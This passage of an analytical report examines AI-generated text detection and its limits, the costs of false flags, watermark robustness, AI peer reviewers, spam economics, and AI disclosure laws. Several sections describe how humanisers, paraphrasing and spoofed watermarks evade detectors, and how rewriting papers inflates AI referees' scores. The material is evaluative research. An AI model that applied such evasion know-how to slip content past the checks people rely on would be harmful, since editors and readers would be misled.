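| 24% | 1% | 2,160 | 76 | 97% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90 | 1 | 99% |

The 24% in the first row is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share of web pages that contained AI text in August 2026. They estimated 12% for pages on the best-connected sites and 28% for pages on the least connected, so a flag is less likely to be correct on the best-connected sites. The last row uses roughly the false-positive rate they found for Pangram 4. With a rate that low, most flags are correct even when AI use is rare, at least for text that is clearly human-written or clearly AI-generated.

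In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the $13,000 Caine Prize for a story that Pangram flagged almost in full. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work". Pangram claims an error rate of 1 in 24,000, but that isn't the chance that a flagged writer is innocent. If readers scanned 24,000 honest stories, they should expect about one false flag, and because people hear mainly about the flags, that could be the only story they talked about. The chance of innocence also depends on how many writers in this position use AI, which nobody knows, and on whether any AI editing took place.

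Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is "probably a pretty solid tool" at scale but that its use in individual cases worries him. A newsroom that scans thousands of articles to estimate how many contain AI text can allow for a known error rate, but an editor can't use that rate to determine whether one particular reporter cheated.

### Who pays for checks and mistakes

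Scanning is the cheapest part of detection. Jabarian and Imas calculated that scanning a passage costs an average of 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.2 cents with Originality.ai and 5.7 cents with GPTZero. Pangram's *AI Detector Accuracy Comparison* lists a subscription at $15 a month for up to 600 scans. Fees can still deter individuals. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, spent about $30 to scan a sample of old coursework and limited the test because of the cost.

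Jabarian and Imas estimate that Pangram costs about 2.3 cents per correctly flagged AI passage, but this counts only the fees for scanning AI passages, and a magazine has to scan the human ones too. Scanning 10,000 submissions at the same fee would cost about $227. If the tool catches 90% of the AI-generated submissions, each correct flag would cost 25 cents when 10% of submissions are AI-generated and $2.52 when 1% are.

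Staff time costs much more. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* advises teachers to treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student and look at the document's revision history. At 30 minutes each, following up the 990 flags in the example with 10% AI-made submissions would take 495 hours. An organisation that acts on the flags alone saves those hours but rejects 90 honest people. Vanderbilt University avoided both problems by switching off Turnitin's detector. In a 2023 blog post quoted by Bloomberg, it said that the tool would otherwise have wrongly flagged hundreds of student papers that year.

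The NeurIPS chairs put most of the burden on authors. They rejected 178 papers outright and requested evidence for 123 others. For each of these, the authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, and an analysis proving that the AI had added no new substance. Even honest authors couldn't meet this requirement if they hadn't kept such a history. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of making finer distinctions. They expect such records to become standard, which would require every author to keep them even though only a few would need them to defend themselves.

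Some of the outright rejections also depended on an author's other papers. Authors could normally appeal a Pangram score of 80%, but not if one of them had another rejected paper. A false flag on one paper could therefore prevent a co-author from defending a different one.

Writers flagged by an AI detector have difficulty defending themselves because it gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has said that the tool can't explain in detail why it flags a text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. DeBoer paid for a Pangram licence to dispute the tool's result. The Authors Guild warns that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive, and says that publishers should never cancel a book based on a detector's result alone.

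Many honest writers now change their work to avoid suspicion. In a *Slate* article quoted by The Week, Alex Kirshner described running drafts through the detector Pangram before publication and rewriting sentences so they would pass. The Reuters Institute reports that other writers add typos on purpose. Writers take on this extra work even if they are never falsely flagged, and readers are also worse off if the writing suffers.

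Writers can also pay ProudlyHuman, a certification company, to confirm that a work is human-made. The company checks text with several AI detectors, so an honest author can pay the fee and still fail because of a false positive. Detector companies therefore get business from writers under suspicion as well as from the institutions that check them.

### What a perfect detector would leave undone

Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a paper was AI-written, not whether it was sound. Suppose a journal receives 700 human papers, of which 140 are sound, and 300 AI-written ones, of which 30 are sound. Rejecting every AI-written paper would raise the share of sound papers only from 17% to 20%. Referees would still have 560 unsound papers to find, and the journal would lose 30 sound ones.

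In the spring of 2026, almost all of the curl project's security reports showed signs of AI use, so rejecting everything AI-made would have discarded nearly all the reports of real flaws.

Readers can still infer something about the effort behind a text from whether a person or an AI wrote it. The NeurIPS chairs argue that reviewers of an AI-written paper can't know whether its authors checked every line, even if they did. Spero makes a similar argument based on a social contract in which a writer spends time shaping an idea and a reader spends time engaging with it. A perfect detector would help readers who want that exchange, though people can also write carelessly without AI.

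Provenance metadata has the same limit. During wars, people often repost real photographs from earlier conflicts with false captions, and even a flawless record of the camera and edits wouldn't correct the caption. Andy Parsons of Adobe, which helps run the coalition behind the standard, told the Reuters Institute that "no technology can accomplish" detecting the truth.

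## Does the contest between generation and detection favour producers or filterers?

Filterers are the editors, maintainers, platforms and readers who sort what arrives. They try to recognise whether an AI made an item and whether it is wrong or worthless, whoever made it. Better models help producers hide an item's origin, because AI output becomes more like human work. But better models also give filterers better tools for judging quality, and work that improves enough to deserve acceptance is no longer slop.

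### A mathematical limit on recognising AI text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the difference between human and AI writing limits how well any detector can perform. They measure this difference by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that an AI text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. TV ranges from 0, if AI writes exactly as people do, to 1, if no text could come from both. If the set with the largest gap contains 60% of AI texts and 10% of human texts, TV is 0.5.

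A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. At a TV of 0.5, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI texts.

Researchers often sum up a detector's performance as its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The limit keeps that curve out of a triangle in the top corner of the plot, whose two equal sides are 1 − TV long. Subtracting the triangle's area, (1 − TV)²/2, from 1 gives the bound:

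AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. For TV = 0.2, it is 0.68.

The proof is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the total variation distance between human and AI text shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it did across four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after reducing the model's vocabulary to five groups of words. They acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate.

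Detector tests give a rough minimum for total variation (TV), because TV limits how accurate any detector can be. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made almost no mistakes on human passages or on passages an AI had written from a short prompt. Unless that result was luck, TV for those texts was about 0.99. The limit therefore doesn't yet hinder detection of ordinary chatbot prose, but it could if companies or users trained models to write like particular people.

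### Why longer texts and repeated samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound allows much better detection when a filterer has several texts from the same source. Small differences add up, so the TV between two collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed rises with 1/TV², so halving the difference requires about four times as many.

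Suppose 55% of an AI's posts contain some turn of phrase, compared with 45% of people's posts. If the posts differ in no other way, the total variation distance between the two kinds is 0.1, and a judgement based on one post would be right only 55% of the time. A filterer who checks whether more than half of an account's posts contain the phrase would be right about 84% of the time with 100 posts and 98% with 400.

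A longer text helps for the same reason, which fits detectors' higher error rates on short reviews. But the simple version of the result assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same source. That assumption fails when someone writes half of their posts and generates the rest.

Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a suspected Twitter bot, whose account may have thousands of posts. In theory, then, the contest favours filterers at platforms that see everything an account does. The theory is much less help to a magazine editor, who may have one story from an unknown author and can't ask for hundreds more.

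### What happens when people disguise AI text

Both results describe the best possible detector. Real detectors perform much worse than this when someone uses a "humaniser", a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero caught between 56% and 87% of abstracts that an AI had written or edited. After a commercial humaniser rewrote the abstracts, each detector caught at most 4%. Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that an AI had only edited, so an author who openly used AI to improve their prose was far more likely to be flagged than one who generated the abstract and disguised it.

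That test used only one humaniser, and others perform very differently. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested 11 commercial humanisers against seven commercial detectors. The average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned ranged from 13% to 96%, depending on the humaniser. The lowest figure was for a humaniser from the company whose tool had almost completely evaded Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts. The two tests used different texts and mostly different detectors, so a humaniser's success rate in one test does little to predict its success in another.

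Disguising a text can also damage it. The 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any, depending on the tool. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases, but the range for numbers and names alone was still 11% to 58%. A careful producer would have to check the facts again, which uses up some of the time that AI saved, but someone who sends slop in bulk probably won't bother.

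Wang and colleagues also found a sign that detection can recover. They asked a newer general-purpose AI model one question about who had produced each passage in a set of US government texts. Its AUROC on humanised text was 0.86, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four older detectors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human passages, it caught 57% of the humanised ones. By the same reasoning as before, TV for these texts was at least about 0.5, so the older detectors were missing differences that still existed. But at its default threshold, the newer model labelled 24% of the human originals as AI-made, too many for any journal to accept.

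Rewriting AI text doesn't always help it evade detection. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small AI model left text as easy to detect as before, or easier, because that model added its own patterns. Heavier rewriting mostly pushed detection scores towards the uncertain middle. Some people also make AI text harder to detect without meaning to, by translating, summarising or paraphrasing it. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which the accuracy of very good classifiers fell by 12 to 13 percentage points after such changes.

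### How well watermarks survive

A watermark deliberately makes AI text differ from human text, so it can bring the total variation distance (TV) between them close to 1 however well the model writes. It also survives small changes. In *ByteMark* (2026), four text watermarks, including Google's SynthID, kept an AUROC above 0.95 after light random edits.

Paraphrasing lowers detection rates far more. *SAMark* (2026) tested SynthID on two AI models and two collections of text, and introduced a new watermark that depends on the meaning of whole sentences instead of individual word choices. The table compares detection rates before and after paraphrasing.

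| Detection method | Caught before | Caught after | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, on AI-written or AI-edited abstracts | 81% to 87% | 2% to 3% | None on abstracts from 2013–2015 |
| GPTZero, on the same abstracts | 56% to 62% | 4% | None on abstracts from 2013–2015 |
| Newer general-purpose model, on government texts | 73% | 57% | 5% |
| SynthID watermark | 99% to 100% | 10% to 44% | 1% |
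| SAMark watermark | 94% to 99% | 73% to 93% | 1% |

The figures come from different texts and different kinds of rewriting, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In other tests, detectors also often missed watermarks after rewriting. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), detection of another watermark after paraphrasing was 35% for one AI model and 57% for another. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that 58 of 59 texts with a detected SynthID watermark lost it after rewriting. In that test, the detector had found only 20% of SynthID's watermarks before the rewriting, a far lower share than in the other studies.

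SAMark's results are encouraging, though they come from its designers. The method takes more than five times as long as SynthID to produce a sentence, because the model generates about 47 words or word fragments for each one it keeps. The AI company would pay for that extra computing, while magazines, schools and readers would benefit. The company's customers could switch to a cheaper model with no watermark, including one that runs on their own computers.

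Watermark detection can also lead to false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that people could write text that a detector wrongly identified as watermarked AI output, which cut one scheme's AUROC from 99.8% to 1.3%. If this became common, even a strong watermark signal would be poor evidence against an individual.

### How much of the checking a computer can do

Filterers judge quality best where a computer can check the whole item. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it came as 17 million lines of Lean,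 a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, but the community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

Rejecting a false proof of the same length would have taken just as little human effort. In Kuhle's model, readers can keep up if the attention needed for a check falls at least as fast as the cost of writing, and formal mathematics easily meets that condition. Nobody needs to know whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author says and decide whether the theorem is interesting. Many correct but pointless theorems would still waste mathematicians' time, much as correct but trivial bug reports wasted the curl team's.

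Code with automated tests comes next. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and a maintainer still has to judge whether the project needs the change.

Computers can check much less of an ordinary research paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could look for formatting errors and invented references, because a person can quickly confirm what it finds. There is no comparable test of whether an experiment was well designed or an argument holds. There may be no correct judgement of a short story, since good readers disagree.

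### Are AI referees good enough?

An AI referee could give filterers the advantage in these fields if its judgement were reliable. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes AI as a possible remedy for the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems.

Baumann and colleagues measured one of those problems by having an AI rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 without adding any experiments. Scores from AI referees rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper, needed no human involvement and broke no conference rule. Many of the changes were stylistic, and most of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the results didn't support. An increase of 0.45 could lift a paper that is just below the acceptance threshold, though not a much weaker one.

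Scores from different AI referees also correlate more with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Human referees make many mistakes too. In an experiment at NeurIPS, other referees would have decided differently on about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues argue that these human errors partly cancel out, whereas AI models share many of theirs, so a producer who finds out what one model scores highly can use it to get high scores from the others.

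Among real ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews, human scores predicted acceptance better, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.71 for AI scores. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the people deciding on acceptance had read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked AI-written.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four AI models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews, though individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. A model that recommends major revision or rejection for every article doesn't help an editor choose among them. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

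The best evidence on the other side is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), which compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, whose work authors had rated very highly. Another AI model and former journal editors judged the reviews blind and rated the AI reviews higher on every criterion. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

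These findings are compatible. Participants in King and Worthington's study wanted advice on drafts and had no reason to write for the AI referee, which didn't make acceptance decisions. Baumann and colleagues tested what happens once authors adapt, but they used older models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. King and Worthington didn't measure the collective effects of a switch to AI reviewing. Journals can already use AI reviews as advice with some confidence, but the evidence for using them to decide which papers to accept is much weaker.

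### How email providers contained spam

Email had a similar problem decades earlier, because sending a million messages costs very little and each recipient has to deal with theirs. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar they earned. The true ratio was probably higher, since the cost figure covers only the United States and the revenue figure covers the whole world. The working-paper version (Reiley and Rao, 2012) puts this ratio at three times that of car theft.

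Filters kept the cost of spam from being far greater. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), email providers blocked the overwhelming majority of spam before it reached even the junk folder. A large provider sees the same message arriving in thousands of inboxes, and when some users mark it as spam, the provider's software learns to look for similar messages. Providers also track which servers send spam and block or delay mail from the worst ones.

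Containing spam was expensive, and some always got through. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes the paper's finding that email servers needed more than five times as much capacity as they would have without spam. People also missed important messages that went to the junk folder. Large providers could filter more cheaply per user, so spam helped concentrate email among a few companies.

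The table compares the conditions that helped email providers with those in three other fields.

| | Email | Code | Research papers | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees most of the items? | A few large providers | GitHub | Nobody, as each journal sees only its own | Amazon, for a large share |
| Do unwanted items look alike? | Very often | Sometimes | Sometimes, as with formulaic health studies | Sometimes |
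| How soon can a recipient recognise a bad one? | Within seconds | Within minutes or hours | Often after hours of reading | Often after paying |
| What record does the sender have? | History of the sending server | Age and activity of the account | Publications and employer | Earlier titles and reviews |

Code comes closest to email because GitHub can see when one account has opened dozens of pull requests in a day across unrelated projects, which no single maintainer can. GitHub could also combine maintainers' reports, as email providers do with users' reports, although people it bans can open new accounts. But it sells an AI coding assistant, so it has some reason not to discourage AI-written code.

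Journals are the least like email providers, because they keep submissions confidential and rarely tell each other what they have rejected. A shared record would save work, but one editor's mistake could then count against an honest author at every journal that used it.

Amazon has plenty of data on publishers and sales, but it has less reason to filter than an email provider does. Amazon takes a share of what each book earns, while an email provider gains nothing from spam and loses users if too much gets through.

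Spam was also easier to trace than most slop because, to make money, spammers had to send people to a shop or persuade them to reply. Conversable Economist notes that shutting down one big spammer in 2009 cut global email traffic by a third. AI slop often comes from thousands of people acting separately, as at *Clarkesworld*, so there may be no single source to shut down.

### Will either side win?

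Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, describe these contests as arms races in which both sides use the same technology. They doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human writing from AI writing, and they expect that defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy". They still want institutions to use it, because institutions need some way to handle the volume of content, but they would rather aim it at fraud than at every use of AI.

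Their prediction is most convincing when the task is to identify the origin of a single text. A producer can run a draft through a public detector as often as they like and send only a version that passes. The humaniser tests show how well this can work. Filterers could respond by lowering their thresholds, but they would then accuse more honest writers.

Filterers have advantages too. Producers can't test their work in advance against a secret, changing filter like Clarke's, and *Clarkesworld* has stayed open for more than three years since the flood of 2023. Many producers of slop also make no effort to hide it, because they send so many items that they expect little from each one. Items that pass today stay on record, so filterers can recheck them later with better detectors. The risk of being caught later matters to a researcher with a career to protect, but hardly at all to someone with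 a throwaway account.

Filterers can hold a lasting advantage in judging some kinds of quality. The proof checker Lean lets them verify that a formal proof is correct, however good AI writing becomes. Software developers could gain some of the same protection from more thorough tests, although these take work to write. In fields that depend on judgement, the evidence currently favours producers who tailor their work to AI referees. Experience with email suggests that filterers do better when they share information, but *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) warns that proposals against spam may wrongly assume that spammers won't adapt.

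Most of the research tests one version of each tool at one time, so it can't show which side is gaining. The leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used publishes new results for humanisers and detectors every month. If it tested both on the same texts each time, it could show within a year or two whether the lead keeps switching between them.

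## Do disclosure and labelling rules shift the cost back to producers?

People who screen content and can't tell how an item was made could ask the person who sent it. Many journals and several governments now require producers to disclose AI use, and some governments also require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. The marking rules have shifted some of the burden to AI companies, but disclosure rules have shifted much less because they mainly add work for people who answer honestly.

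### Who does the work under each kind of rule

| | Who does the work | What the recipient still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by the producer | The person who used AI | Decide whether to believe people who declare nothing |
| Label from a platform | The platform, which has to detect AI content | Allow for missed items and false positives |
| Machine-readable mark | The AI company, which adds a watermark or metadata | Run software that can read the mark |

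A disclosure takes a minute to write, so it burdens producers mainly by putting off readers or buyers. When a platform mislabels an honest creator's work, the creator has to contest the label. A machine-readable mark doesn't depend on the sender's honesty, but someone who wants to hide their use of AI can paraphrase the text or use a model that adds no mark.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duties between "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them professionally. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person, place or event. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to notice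 these disclosures without special tools, so a hidden mark isn't enough.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

The AI Act's exemptions cover most of the cases in which checking takes the most work. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers don't have to mark source code, very short outputs or the results of standard editing. People who use AI for personal purposes don't have to disclose it, even if they post a deepfake on social media, unless they regularly earn money from it. Someone who sends a generated story to *Clarkesworld* or a generated cover letter to an employer doesn't have to disclose it, because neither is published to inform the public.

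Deployers can also leave public-interest text unlabelled if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. A news site that publishes AI articles unread therefore has to label them or pay someone to check them, which moves part of the work of verification from readers to the publisher. But academic peer review counts as human review, so a journal can use the exemption by relying on its referees' unpaid work.

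Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that built both the AI system and the model behind it, as well as AI systems that are part of very large platforms. When it finds a breach, it can charge the company the full cost of supervision.

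Enforcement has barely begun. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office, which started work on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. According to the report, common technical standards for marking AI content are still unfinished.

### The code of practice on marking

The Commission published a voluntary code in June to help companies comply, and 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list names neither the image generator Midjourney nor the music generator Suno. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. Such codes don't create a legal presumption that a signatory complies, according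 to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July amendment.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* reports that no single marking technique is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough to meet the law's requirements. The code therefore encourages companies to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks.

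Text had been the hardest medium to mark, and AI companies had done little about it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models, and that other developers who signed the code will add their own watermarks. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't raise the cost of generating text or identify the user. One of the code's lead drafters said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The drafters and major providers settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words. That would cover a short story but not most product reviews, which averaged 80 words in one of the detector tests.

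If each AI company uses its own watermark, a magazine could have to run a separate detector for each one. Google has made some progress on this problem for its own system. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency across platforms.

### Rules in four other countries

| Law | Who must act | Main limits and exemptions | Penalty |
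|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible labels and metadata, users declare AI content, and platforms check for both | A service can leave off the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling | Set by other Chinese laws |
| California's AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026 after a 2025 amendment | AI companies with over a million monthly users add hidden marks and offer a free detection tool | Doesn't cover text | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
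| India's amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026 | AI tools and platforms label content, and large social media companies ask users for a declaration and check it | Doesn't cover text or routine editing | Platforms can lose their legal protection for what users post |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer generative AI | Doesn't cover people who only use AI to make content | Up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 |

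China and India give platforms the most work because platforms there have to check what users declare. China's measures have separate labels for confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. These reflect uncertainty better than a simple yes or no, but a "suspected" label can still harm someone who made the work without AI. California's 2025 amendment adds duties for large platforms from January 2027, including a ban on knowingly stripping provenance data. South Korea's government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

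The laws in California and India don't cover text, which makes up most of what editors, referees and employers have to check. None of these laws requires a contributor to tell a maintainer that an AI wrote a pull request, so open-source projects have to write and enforce their own rules.

### How many people comply?

For the largest study of disclosure, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading academic journals in January 2025. Of these journals, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the rest. They also examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing.

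Disclosure rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, He and Bu estimate, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough because their method estimates how much AI writing a large group of papers contains but can't identify which ones contain it.

They may also have missed some disclosures, because they searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Some journals collect declarations in cover letters or submission forms, which readers never see. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a report on medical journals, gives much higher figures for the BMJ's journals, where disclosure rose from 4.5% to 7.3% between April and October 2024. Researchers may be more willing to tell an editor they used AI than to say so in print. Even so, 7.3% is probably well below the share who use it.

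Journal policies don't seem to have changed how much authors use AI. He and Bu found that AI writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. There is also little sign that the policies increased disclosure, since about two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with policies, and 70% of journals had one. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and a recent policy would have had no time to take effect. Most of these policies also allow AI for writing and editing, so the growth in AI writing doesn't show that authors were breaking a ban.

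Journals rarely act when authors fail to disclose AI use. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) collected 500 published examples, many containing telltale chatbot phrases. Publishers had corrected only a very small minority of them. Readers had found these phrases without a detector, so difficulty of detection can't explain why publishers corrected so few.

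The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) argues that disclosure policies "lack teeth" and that many researchers treat AI use as similar to plagiarism. Its author owns an editing company that is getting a surge of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. Some researchers are therefore paying to hide AI use that most journals would have allowed if it had been declared.

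Compliance is poor elsewhere too. People soon stopped answering curl's declaration form honestly, and contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos from the 2026 US midterm campaign that were made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose it, according to Fortune. Some of those uses were as minor as replacing stock footage, and the law didn't always require disclosure.

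Platforms have also failed to pass on marks that AI companies had added. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its provenance metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger audit that year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests took place before the EU's duties began, so they need repeating.

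### Why concealing AI use can pay

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators who publish on a platform and choose between working by hand, using AI openly and using AI secretly. A handmade item is worth 1 to the audience, and an AI-made item is worth *v* if the audience doesn't know its origin. If the audience learns that AI made it, the value drops to a fraction *f* of *v*, which is lower for audiences that dislike AI. The platform detects AI with probability β. If it catches a creator concealing AI use, it imposes a penalty *p*, and the audience's loss of trust cuts the item's value again by a factor *k*.

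Before the platform's commission and the cost of making the item, the average payoffs are:

- **Disclose:** *fv*
- **Conceal:** (1 − β)*v* + β(*fkv* − *p*)

Suppose an item earns $100 if nobody knows that an AI made it and $50 if it is labelled as AI-generated. The platform catches 60% of concealed AI items, and a creator who is caught earns $40, a fifth less than with a label. A creator who conceals AI use therefore has a 40% chance of earning $100 and a 60% chance of earning $40, for an average of $64, compared with $50 for one who discloses it.

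Disclosure pays only if the penalty for concealment exceeds about $23 or the platform catches more than five in six concealers. If the platform caught only one in ten, a rate below the range Wu and colleagues consider, the penalty would have to exceed $440. If it caught nobody, no penalty would be high enough. A journal that requires disclosure but never checks is close to this position.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with these values for detection and lost trust, a 30% commission, and handmade items whose production cost is half of what they earn. The table adds the assumptions that AI work is as good as handmade work and costs half as much to produce. As in the paper, creators' audiences range evenly from those that reject all labelled AI content to those that don't mind it at all.

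| | No disclosure rule | Rule without a penalty | Rule with an $11 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| Creators who use AI and disclose it | | 23% | 36% |
| Creators who use AI and conceal it | | 26% | 0% |
| Creators who use AI, with no duty to disclose | 60% | | |
| Items that are AI-made but unlabelled | 24% | 11% | 0% |
| Platform's revenue per item | $26.81 | $26.88 | $28.09 |
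| Creators' average profit per item | $27.44 | $25.07 | $24.46 |

A penalty of $11 is enough here because creators whose audiences most dislike AI would rather work by hand than disclose. All AI-generated work is then labelled, and nobody pays the penalty. The rule does move costs to creators, whose average profit falls by about $3, while the platform gains only about $1.30. Creators who disclose their use of AI lose part of their audience even though their work is as good as anyone else's.

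A platform that sets its own rules won't always want disclosure. With these numbers, it gains from a disclosure rule when AI work is worth between about 64% and 136% as much as handmade work. Below that range nobody uses AI, so the rule makes no difference. Above it, labels put audiences off work that is better than the handmade alternative, and the platform earns more without them. If AI saves only a tenth of the cost of working by hand, the range narrows to between 93% and 107%. Better detection can also reduce the platform's profit once AI work is good enough, which gives the platform a reason to limit detection. If the public wants disclosure, this is an argument for requiring it by law, since a platform may drop its own rule once the rule stops being profitable.

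The model leaves out some of the most important harms. Each creator makes only one item, so nobody floods the platform with slop. Viewers' time counts only through the revenue they generate. Wu and colleagues also assume that creators can remove a false flag from handmade work through a free appeal. At 60% accuracy, the platform would wrongly flag 40% of handmade items, and an appeal can take a lot of work, as it did for the NeurIPS authors who had to produce version histories. The $3 loss is therefore only part of the burden on honest creators.

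### What labels do to readers' beliefs

Experiments support the model's assumption that labels reduce trust, though the size of the effect varies. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume that an AI had written the whole headline without supervision, so a more precise label might do less harm to someone who had used AI only for editing.

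Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still if someone else exposed it. Disclosure is therefore better for anyone who expects to be caught, but most authors in He and Bu's data had little reason to expect that.

Labels don't always change how readers respond to a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling participants that an AI had written the arguments made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved, how accurate they judged the arguments to be or how willing they were to share them. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label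 believed it, so they hadn't ignored it. Readers may care less about whether an AI wrote something when they can judge the argument for themselves than when they have to take a headline on trust.

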